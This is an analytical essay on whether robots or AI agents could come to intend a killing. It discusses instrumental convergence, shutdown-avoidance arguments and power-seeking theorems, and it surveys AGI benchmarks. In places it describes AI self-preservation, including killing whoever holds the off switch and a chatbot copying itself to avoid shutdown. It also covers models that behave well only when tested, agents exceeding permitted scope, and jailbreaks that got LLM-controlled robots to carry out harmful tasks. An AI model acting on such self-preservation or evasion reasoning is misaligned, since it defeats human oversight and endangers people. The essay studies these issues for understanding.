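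A robot could kill out of curiosity, without any ill will. If it were rewarded for surprise, it might push Ann down a flight of stairs because it could not yet predict how she would land. It would not have intended her death if it didn't foresee that the fall would kill her, but it would have if it wanted to observe a death. In that case, the killing would be intrinsically motivated in the machine-learning sense. But pushing Bob would have served the same purpose, and once the robot could predict what happens to people on stairs, it would have no further reason to push anyone.

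Di Paolo's robot, which so far exists only as a thought experiment, could more easily develop a grudge against Ann in particular if she kept giving it jobs that made it overheat. He expects it to start by asking whether the job could wait.

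## Could a wish to kill arise that nobody put there?

A delivery robot might come to want Ann dead in several ways. Someone could order it to kill her. Its training could leave it with a hostile disposition that no trainer wanted. It could have a harmless goal and find Ann in the way. Or it could begin to want her death for its own sake, without the wish growing out of any earlier desire. Films most often show this last possibility, which is the hardest to make sense of.

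### Orders and habits

An order can lead to a death without mentioning one. If Ann's employer told the robot to deliver the parcel and added that nothing else mattered, he would remove any reason it had to spare her, perhaps without thinking of her. Rolf and Crook describe a milder case in *What if*. An owner sends a household robot to get cash from a bank machine. At home the robot is allowed to pick up anything its owner wants, so it may have no concept of other people's property. If the withdrawal fails, it may steal the money.

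Training can leave similar gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes several cases. An agent rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to collect keys for their own sake, and it ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Nobody wanted either result. A violent disposition could presumably arise in the same way, if hurting people coincided with something the trainers rewarded.

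Thorstad doubts that such failures will grow into anything terrible. He points out that the examples mostly involve very simple systems, whereas any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave good moral reasons. This is somewhat reassuring, because a system that understands an instruction is less likely to carry it out in a monstrous way. But a system that can explain why something is wrong may not act on that knowledge. The clever module in Alexander's blue-shooting robot contained accurate knowledge of how projectors work, but the robot still fired its laser at the hologram.

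### Why AlphaZero stays at its board

Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that machines can't acquire new desires by themselves. They start from David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On this view, learning more doesn't give a machine a new desire, just as improving a map doesn't supply a destination. They define desiring something as being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about, which doesn't require any feeling.

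Observation can correct a belief. If I believe it is raining, I can look out of the window and see that I am wrong, but nothing I see there can show me that I ought to want rain. I can come to want it because I already want something else, such as a good harvest, or because an outside influence has changed what I want. For a machine, Jebari and Lundborg say, that influence could be a programmer or natural selection.

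Jebari and Lundborg call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it gives rise to a desire for this salad today and another one tomorrow. AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human, has a very unproductive desire, which is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. From this it can derive a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not a desire to win chess matches, which would lead it to look for opponents. They conclude that a specialised machine cannot become a *general agent*, one whose desires can guide action in many situations, merely by becoming more intelligent.

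Jebari and Lundborg consider an apparent counterexample from the physicist Max Tegmark. A program steers a character through a maze and earns points for saving sheep. A wolf can kill the character, so the program learns to avoid the wolf, and Tegmark thinks it has acquired a desire to stay alive. Jebari and Lundborg reply that the program has only learned which sequence of moves scores well and would not avoid a different predator.

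This seems right for AlphaZero, which would not start to want Ann dead however good it became at chess. But the argument rules out only desires that arise entirely from within. The paper accepts that somebody could build a general agent without realising it. Its example is a machine with the goal of making pig iron from ore. At first the machine is too stupid to do much harm, but later it learns that there is ore under people's houses and that people resent being moved. The paper described such a machine as unlikely to result from a mistake and quite unlike existing AI.

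Language models make that last judgement look dated. Their training text shows people acting from every kind of motive, and a model connected to tools can take a goal stated in one sentence and pursue it in settings that its developers never considered. Such a model is much closer to the pig-iron machine than to AlphaZero. This does not refute the argument, because training on human text is itself an outside influence, and a very broad one. But an outside influence need not involve anyone choosing what the machine will want. No engineer decides which motives a model should pick up from revenge tragedies and murder confessions, so a desire can come from outside the machine without anyone having put it there.

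A model can write a jealous husband's lines without being hostile to anyone, just as a novelist can. But it learns patterns of motive, such as jealousy, from its training text, and a prompt or later training might turn these into a lasting disposition.

Rolf and Crook describe another way for a machine to form goals outside its design. Ordinary planning software breaks a given goal into sub-goals, which stay within what the designer specified. A robot that had learned to estimate how good different situations are could imagine situations it had never encountered, estimate their value and aim for the best one. With no chores left, it might predict that its owner would be happy if there were a cake, and bake one. It might also notice that the neighbour's barking dog annoys its owner, and kill the dog.

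If the robot had killed the neighbour instead of the dog, it would have killed a particular person whom nobody told it to harm. The goal would be new in that no designer thought of it. But the robot would have killed the neighbour to please its owner, which it wanted to do all along. Many desires that seem new would probably turn out to be means to an existing goal.

### The roboticist at the plug

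Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that even a harmless final goal can make killing useful. He gave an early version of this argument at a conference on artificial general intelligence. Another speaker had just discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. According to *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro told the audience that chess robots could be harmful too.

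*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it believes that a certain roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him. Nothing in its goal counts against murder, so the robot "will become a killer out of the drive for self-protection". Omohundro reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument.

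This robot and AlphaZero both play chess, but the robot wants to win games in the real world, which is a productive desire. Its behaviour would therefore not surprise Jebari and Lundborg, who say that a machine with the goal of making paperclips could come to want to eliminate people who might stop it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He first defends the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make a machine kind. He then argues for the *instrumental convergence thesis*, that some instrumental goals, including survival and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Such an agent would often have a reason to eliminate threats to itself or its goals.

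For a program that can copy itself, survival may mean only that something with its goal keeps running, whatever happens to any one machine. A technician about to change that goal could then be a greater threat than one about to unplug a single computer.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell reduced the argument to a single choice in a 2019 exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some probability p, however small, that a human will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and pressing the button costs nothing, then

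value of leaving the human alone = 1 − p

value of pressing the button = 1

and the robot presses for any p above zero. Russell stressed that it needs no hatred, no desire for power and no survival instinct.

The result is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the robot loses nothing by pressing the button. If the robot gives the human's life a weight of c, pressing is worth 1 − c, and the robot presses only if p is greater than c. The delivery robot likewise killed Ann only if the weight it gave her life was less than 7. The calculation doesn't establish how much weight a real system would give to a life. It also leaves out other people, who will try to shut the robot down if it kills the person at the switch. Killing that person is therefore usually a bad way to stay switched on, and locking a door would often work better.

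### A theorem about power

The informal argument relies on the claim that survival helps with *most* goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) sets out to prove a version of this claim. It uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, in which the world has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and each action moves it to another state with known probabilities. A reward function R gives every state a number, and an optimal agent chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible.

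They define the power of a state s as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not choose where it starts. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

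Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off for good can only stay off, where the reward averages ½, so its power is ½. An agent that can settle permanently either where it is or in one other state will choose the better of the two. The better of two random numbers averages ⅔, so this agent's power is ⅔.

The theorem concerns which actions are optimal when the values in any reward function are shuffled among states. If a robot can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and the rewards are 10, 5, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. Being off has the highest reward in only six, so in the other 18 the robot does better by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents that maximize their average reward in the long run. Such agents tend not to end up in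 any one given resting state, and since an agent can't leave the "off" state, they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best not to die straight away, even though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

Turner and colleagues note that agents in real tasks can rarely observe everything and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they do not yet understand formally when such agents would disempower others. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later extended the analysis to decision-makers that are far from optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a further extension by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who argued that an agent which learns some goal consistent with its training will probably avoid shutdown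 in a new situation. It also cites Turner's warning that reward is not what trained systems optimise, and it leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a loss.

Thorstad objects to predicting a robot's behaviour by counting states, and tests the method by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the robot only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 places to settle and the rest of the world has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 97 shuffles out of 100. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would walk in and stay. If that is right, Dreamland is an easy way to make them harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, then counting states is not a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

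Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent by imagining it with shuffled goals. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Neither upbringing nor training sets values by shuffling them, although the keys and the tomatoes show that training can fail to produce the intended goal.

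These objections weaken the theorem as a forecast but don't refute its central idea. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a different mathematical setting and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He adds that the claim may predict little, because often nobody can say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, unlike a delivery robot with one woman in its way.

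### Instincts and errands

Some critics think the whole worry comes from projecting our own history on to machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together in our ancestors. Intelligence, like horns or claws, is an adaptation that helps an animal reach its goals, but evolution supplied the goals, including survival. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet the females do not seek dominance. AI systems did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct or an urge to dominate.

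This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a sufficiently clever computer will naturally become ambitious. It doesn't answer Russell, whose robot has no instincts and presses the button so that it can get the coffee. It is also less reassuring about language models than about the systems of 2019. Although language models did not evolve by natural selection, they were trained on text by people who did, and who wrote a great deal about staying alive and getting their own way.

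Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disputes the instrumental argument. In 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would realise that it had to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Mitchell replied that people do not behave this way, since someone asked for a cup of coffee does not try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. Mitchell thinks the idea of an intelligence that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences is modelled on large corporations, a view she credits to the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang.

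She is right about people, probably because they care about many things besides coffee. Thorstad makes a similar point about money. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Showing that an agent will do something therefore takes more than showing that it would be useful to the agent.

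Bostrom also considered modest goals. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if the agent had nothing better to do and checking had no downside, it would never have a reason to stop. A person fetching coffee has a reason to stop because she wants to get back to her desk. But she might behave very differently if she were carrying insulin to a dying child and a man was blocking the door.

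Hinton and Mitchell therefore disagree mainly about what kind of agent people are building. A language-model agent gets its task from a prompt, but it also has many dispositions from training, including a tendency to refuse to hurt people. That makes it more like Mitchell's coffee fetcher than Russell's, though a prompt can make it more like Russell's. Hinton told an audience that a chatbot copied itself to another server because it did not want to be shut down, but according to Quanta Magazine, the researchers who ran the test had instructed the model to achieve its goal at all cost. Di Paolo, the enactivist, would also reject Hinton's premise, since he thinks survival must be a system's basic concern and not a subgoal.

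### Could people breed a survival instinct by accident?

Zador and LeCun's argument depends on AI having no history of natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks it now has one. Boudry (2025) summarises his case in *The Selfish Machine*. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection requires only variation, inheritance, and differences in survival and reproduction that depend on the varying traits. AI systems differ from one another, later versions descend from earlier ones, and the weaker ones fail in the market. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents best help them beat their rivals, and expects those agents to be deceptive and to seek power.

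The philosopher Boudry, who worked on his reply with Simon Friederich, accepts that Lewontin's conditions hold but denies that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and most are friendly because breeders do not breed from aggressive ones. Similarly, developers, customers and regulators decide which AI systems survive, and they want helpful ones. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become safer because passengers insist on it. Even a hostile government that wanted killer robots would not want robots that might kill their makers. He repeated the argument in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*.

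The comparison with dogs is persuasive as long as breeders can see what they are breeding. Boudry quotes Darwin: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A developer who discards every model that behaves badly in tests is selecting for good behaviour, but also for good behaviour *in tests*. A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave well only then. The comparison also depends on people continuing to do the selecting. Boudry grants that if superintelligent systems ever competed in a truly Darwinian setting, they might well evolve a lust for dominance and resist being unplugged. He cites a military project imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of the factory that makes more robots.

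Even robots bred in that park would not hate Ann in particular. Selection could give them a strong drive to survive, but she would be in danger only if she threatened their survival or had something they needed. A robot would need some history involving her to want her death as an end in itself.

### Whose wish would it be?

Suppose a robot comes to want Ann dead because of how it was trained or because of something else it wants. The wish would not be somebody else's just because it had outside causes, even if the robot's makers called it a malfunction. Human desires have outside causes too, and people still have desires of their own.

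The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test for whether a desire is a person's own that does not depend on where the desire came from. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he compared drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his addiction and wants not to act on it, so when he takes the drug, he is moved by a force he does not identify with. Another is glad to have the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt thought the second man makes the desire his own by endorsing it. He used the term *wanton* for someone who does not care which of his desires he acts on.

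A robot that reported its hostility toward Ann and asked a technician to remove it would resemble the unwilling addict. If it fought to keep the hostility, that would be only weak evidence that it endorsed the wish, because even a wanton could have an instrumental reason to resist. Almost any agent has such a reason to protect its final goals, since it is less likely to achieve them if someone changes them. Omohundro expects his chess robot, for example, to resist having checkers added to its goals, because it would then play less chess.

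Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, argued that endorsing a desire isn't enough to make someone morally responsible for acting on it. In one of his examples, manipulators erase a very kind woman's values while she sleeps and replace them with those of a ruthless killer. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, approves of the desire when she reflects on it, and kills him. She endorses her desire as fully as the original killer endorses his, but Mele thinks the killer is morally responsible and she is not. The killer hardened himself over many years, whereas the manipulators bypassed her ability to examine and change her own values.

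If a hacker retrained a well-behaved robot to hate Ann, the robot would be in much the same position as this woman. A robot's first training is different because it overrides no earlier values. But a newly trained robot, unlike the killer, has had no chance to shape its own character. A robot that had kept records of its conduct for years, and had been able to revise its aims, would have a better claim to an intent of its own.

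Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to question whether anyone is responsible for what they do. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), he describes four versions of a Professor Plum who kills a Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his community trained him to do so as a child. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. In every version he endorses his desire and responds to reasons. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first version, and he finds no difference between any version and the next that would make Plum responsible. Michael McKenna and others argue in the opposite direction, that if the ordinary Plum can be responsible, so can the manipulated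 one.

A trained robot would be roughly like the second and third Plums. Whether it would be responsible depends on who is right about them, and on whether it could reflect on its desires as Plum does. But Pereboom, Mele and their critics all assume that Plum means to kill Ms White and that the woman means to kill her neighbour, and the manipulation raises doubts about blame only because those intentions exist.

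It also matters whether anybody wanted the result. If one of Ann's enemies trained the robot to kill her, the robot could have a real intention, but it would be carrying out the enemy's purpose. If the wish was an unwanted result of training, the engineers may have been negligent, but they had no such purpose. Similarly, a father who brings up a violent son may be partly to blame for what the son does without sharing the son's wish to kill a neighbour. If the robot's wish guided its plans in many situations and lasted without anyone's encouragement, it would be reasonable to call it the robot's own.

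## How much general intelligence would it take?

A robot with a lasting wish of its own to see Ann dead would still need the ability to act on it. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, has both. It kills the astronaut Frank Poole and three hibernating crewmen after learning that the crew may disconnect it. In the 1990s, Dennett wrote his essay on whether this was murder. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had by then beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a game, and Dennett used it to work out what a computer would need before it could be guilty of anything.

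### Why Deep Blue is innocent

Dennett attributes purposes and beliefs to Deep Blue. While Kasparov was attacking its king, it worked out that it had time to capture a stray pawn, a move that none of the watching grandmasters would have dared to consider. Its designers did not find the winning moves, so Dennett credits Deep Blue with the win, just as he would credit Kasparov rather than Kasparov's teachers. He doubts that such skeletal beliefs and desires amount to *mens rea*, but finds it hard to say what is missing as long as the machine only plays chess. Deep Blue has no opportunity to do wrong, because it cannot think of cheating and no legal chess move is a crime.

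To change that, Deep Blue's designers would have to equip it to deal with more than chess. A human grandmaster might throw a game to save a life, or win one as part of a murder plot, because he knows about things other than chess. Deep Blue would need far richer perception and the ability to handle what it perceived in real time while pursuing several projects at once. It would also have to monitor its own thinking for bad habits and dead ends. Dennett calls a system that can do this a *higher-order intentional system*, one with beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Deep Blue does avoid searching the same line of play twice, but only because its designers fixed that policy. HAL, by contrast, notices when something is new to it and complains that it can't put certain stories out of its mind.

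Dennett makes higher-order states, such as beliefs about one's own beliefs, a condition of moral responsibility, but intention doesn't require them. A cat stalking a bird presumably has none, yet it is still trying to catch the bird. So a robot could intend to kill Ann without being something anyone could reasonably blame. For intention alone, the wider world and the richer perception matter more than higher-order states.

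Dennett thought that a "modicum" of understanding of human life would be enough, since we hold plenty of unimaginative people responsible for what they do. But he estimated that programming even this much into a machine by hand would take hundreds of person-centuries. He placed his hopes instead in Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT that was supposed to learn by growing up among people. Language models have since acquired much of this knowledge from text.

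### What the killer would have to know

If HAL came to trial, Dennett would argue that disconnecting it was not murder, because the astronaut removed its memory modules without destroying them. This left HAL in something like a coma, though it may not have understood how that differed from death. A robot could make the opposite mistake about people. If its owners had often switched it off and on again, it might suppose that Ann would also restart. It would then be planning to stop her, perhaps by fatal means, but not to kill her.

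To form this intent, the robot must know that people are alive and that death is permanent. It must also recognise its intended victim from one day to the next and predict what that person will do. It has to plan over many steps. It also has to keep its purpose when interrupted, since Bratman treats an intention as a settled plan. Narrow systems already have each of these abilities to some degree.

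| Competence | A narrow system that has some of it | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that people can die | A hospital monitor that predicts cardiac arrest | The danger is a fall or a cold night |
| Recognising one individual over time | Face-matching software | Ann alters her face, and only her habits give her away |
| Predicting that person | A program that has learned when she leaves for work | She realises that something is following her |
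| Planning over many steps | A chess program | Nobody has listed the possible moves |
| Keeping a purpose across interruptions | A thermostat that stores its setting through a power cut | The purpose stays the same but the means must change |

An engineer could combine such parts into a machine that hunts one particular woman. But he would have to foresee the situations the machine would face and decide what it should do in each, so most of the plan would be his. A machine needs broad intelligence mainly to form the plan itself.

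Breadth also affects whether the robot is really aiming at Ann's death. The guarantee test is whether it would still act if her death were already certain. Suppose Ann has swallowed a fatal dose of poison. A robot that understands poison can recognize that it needn't do anything more to bring about her death. But a robot that knows of only one kind of death, being struck by a robot, will keep attacking, and one may doubt that it was aiming at her death at all.

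An intended killing takes a wide range of abilities, but most of them only at a modest level. The age of criminal responsibility in England is ten, so English law accepts that a child of ten can form the intent for murder.

### Four ways to measure generality

Researchers disagree about how to measure such breadth. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game or problem that a computer could simulate. One of their examples is guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads, for a reward of a dollar. Their score for an agent π is

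Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V, which is at most 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and the third was chess. (A real description of chess would be much longer.) Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. Deep Blue gets full marks at chess and nothing elsewhere, so it scores 1/1024, or about 0.001. A crude learner that gets half marks in the two simple environments and nothing at chess scores 1/16 + 1/64, or about 0.078, 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that a program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned the most reward would outscore Deep Blue. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov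 would still be a strong player but Deep Blue would be useless.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter are not sure that people would score well, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Each environment supplies its own reward, so the score measures how well an agent pursues the goals it is given, not whether it has any others.

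The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two people speak equally good Danish, but one learned it in a year and the other in ten, the first did better by this standard. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by his organisation ARC Prize, defines *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The organisation's ARC-AGI-3 test gives players unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and counts their actions. ARC Prize set a human baseline by trying the games on about 500 members of the public.

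*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates an AI system's performance separately from its breadth. It has five levels of performance. The lowest, "Emerging", means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, and the three higher levels begin at the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile, and better than everyone. A general system must reach its level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, but does not need a body. The paper has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to having only two. They use five degrees instead.

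Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their test from human psychology. They compare a machine with a well-educated adult in ten domains, such as mathematics, vision and working memory, and each domain counts for 10% of the score. The reasoning domain includes planning and *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. By August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues had not added a newer model to the project's website.

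The same system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Deep Blue gets a tiny score on Legg and Hutter's formula, but *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), using a version of the levels table, puts it on the second-highest level for narrow AI. GPT-4 scored 27% on the ten-part test. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level, whereas Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that year that such models were already AGI.

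Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. Adding up the domain scores hides this weakness, because a high score in mathematics offsets a zero in long-term memory. Multiplying the ten scores instead would make GPT-5's overall score zero. But for intending to kill someone, the lack of memory matters only if the plan has to last. A man with severe amnesia could intend to kill the person in front of him, but he would need to write himself notes to pursue her for a week.

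Full marks on the ten-part test would also not settle whether a machine could act on its own initiative, since it might pass all ten parts without ever starting anything itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the test leaves out autonomous agency and does not specify whether answering prompts is enough.

### Has the threshold been crossed?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. According to Duignan's *Chapter 8 AGI-ism* (2026), an article in *Nature* had already declared the problem of creating AGI solved. In June, by contrast, *From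 AGI to ASI* (2026) described current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 explain some of the excitement. In the spring, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the test and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Opus 4.7 is the model that filled thirty hours on an island with projects of its own, so a model can score low on this test and still show a good deal of initiative. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. When ARC Prize also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, it scored up to 99.9%, and at its highest effort setting it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world.

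The researchers Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagree about what AI still lacks. Agüera y Arcas believes that mastering language makes everything else possible. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, thinks that he could do everything Astra does, only more slowly, and that it lacks a creative spark.

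Neither limitation would make Ann much safer, because a killer can learn slowly and lack creativity. A machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would have more ability than the killing required. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends looking at particular dangerous abilities instead of waiting for AGI, since a system may be a security threat even if it can't fold clothes. The same approach suits an intended killing, which depends on the five competences and not on whether the machine counts as AGI.

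### What agents can do in late 2026

The evidence is strongest for planning. One common measure is a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a person if the model completes such tasks about half the time. According to akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*, the evaluator METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours in February 2026. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) covers Agents' Last Exam, a harder test made up of long professional tasks. In July an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 30.6% of the tasks and averaged 53.6 points out of 100. OpenAI later reported 59.3% for Astra, presumably also an average score.

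A system can fail at many tasks and still intend to do them. As Ashton observed, an assassin who expects to miss still intends to kill. These scores help estimate how likely an agent is to succeed at a long plan, which affects how dangerous it is.

In one ARC-AGI-3 experiment, Astra could also write and run its own software. In a maze full of guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to find routes, handle the rules of combat and predict the patrols, then another to check its predictions against what it saw. Hunting a person would require planning of this kind, but a person would be harder to predict than patrols that follow fixed rules. Ann, for example, might turn round because she had forgotten her keys or because she had seen the robot.

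It is harder to establish how well models predict people like Ann. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose ten faculties that a general system should have, including social cognition and executive functions such as planning. They want to compare machines with a representative sample of adults on each faculty, which would be more useful here than a single score. But they report large gaps in existing tests of social cognition, learning, and *metacognition*. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, which resembles what Dennett found missing in Deep Blue.

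Recognising and predicting one person over several weeks also depends on memory, which is still unreliable in current models. *DyadMem* (October 2026) tested 20 models on what they remembered from working with users. When given the right memories, the models answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly. When they had to build and search their own records, the 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 47.7%, and the four proprietary models averaged 57.4%. Both groups were also poor at revising records, averaging 18.6% and 24.5% respectively on a score for making the right changes, even when they started from correct records.

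A robot with such a memory might still be waiting for Ann a week after she left her job. Remembering its purpose should be easier, because "stop Ann" fits on one line of a notebook. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the software around the model preserved more of its earlier thinking, which suggests that some of the weakness lies in that software.

A single system also has to have all five competences. In September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. AGI Society uses this case to warn against crediting one system with the work of several.

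On this evidence, the best agents of late 2026 have enough general ability to understand what killing Ann would mean and to work out how it might happen. They are much less reliable at keeping track of her for weeks. Burnell and colleagues add that what a system can do differs from what it tends to do, and one can rise while the other falls. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to test whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the more capable Astra never did.

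### The same models in a body

Robots lag far behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives their success rate as 89.4% on a simulated test of handling objects, but only 12% on real household tasks, where the positions of objects are less predictable. Self-driving cars do much better. Waymo's were making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities. These cars detect people and predict their movements, which partly covers two of the five competences, but they don't need to know which pedestrian is Ann.

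Clumsiness protects people less than one might expect from the 12% figure. The cart that killed Robert Williams could only fetch castings. A robot that often drops plates may still be heavy enough to crush somebody, and a language-model agent with no body could act through other machines or people.

Some tests examine whether the model controlling a robot recognises dangerous instructions. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) gave language-model planners 750 household tasks in a simulated home, many of them hazardous to people or property. The most cautious planner refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous instructions. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues used an automated method to reword harmful requests, such as one for a robot dog to deliver a bomb. They tested it on the dog, a wheeled robot and a self-driving model, often with a 100% success rate.

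Both tests are two years old, and today's models may do better. The tests also don't show why a robot complied. A planner that agrees to put something dangerous on the stove may have missed the danger or noticed it and gone ahead. A robot that refuses a plain request but obeys a disguised one has at least some grasp of what the plain request would do. In either case, the purpose comes from the person giving the order, so compliance is not evidence that the robot formed its own intent.

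A robot's refusal can reveal how much it understands. Suppose Ann's employer orders a delivery robot to drive through the loading bay, and it declines because Ann is asleep behind the boxes and the impact would kill her. If that is its real reason, the robot knows who she is, that the impact would kill her, and that death is permanent. It would need the same knowledge to intend to kill her, so training robots to refuse dangerous orders may also give them some of what they would need to form that intent.

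## Would the machine have to be conscious?

A robot might refuse to drive into the sleeping Ann, or decide to do it, without feeling anything. Philosophers disagree about whether such a robot could mean to kill her, partly because they treat several different claims as one. One is that only something conscious can intend a killing, and a weaker one is that consciousness is necessary for being to blame for it. People also often assume that a killer must hate the victim, or at least feel something about them.

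A killer doesn't have to hate his victim to intend the death. A hired killer who feels nothing about his victim is still a murderer, and none of the Model Penal Code's four grades of culpability mentions a feeling. Strong emotion is more likely to help a defendant, since the Code reduces murder to manslaughter if the killer was under an extreme emotional disturbance that had a reasonable explanation. So the robot's lack of feeling towards Ann would not show that it lacked intent. But the hired killer is conscious and presumably has feelings about other things, such as his fee, so his case doesn't show that something with no feelings at all could intend a death.

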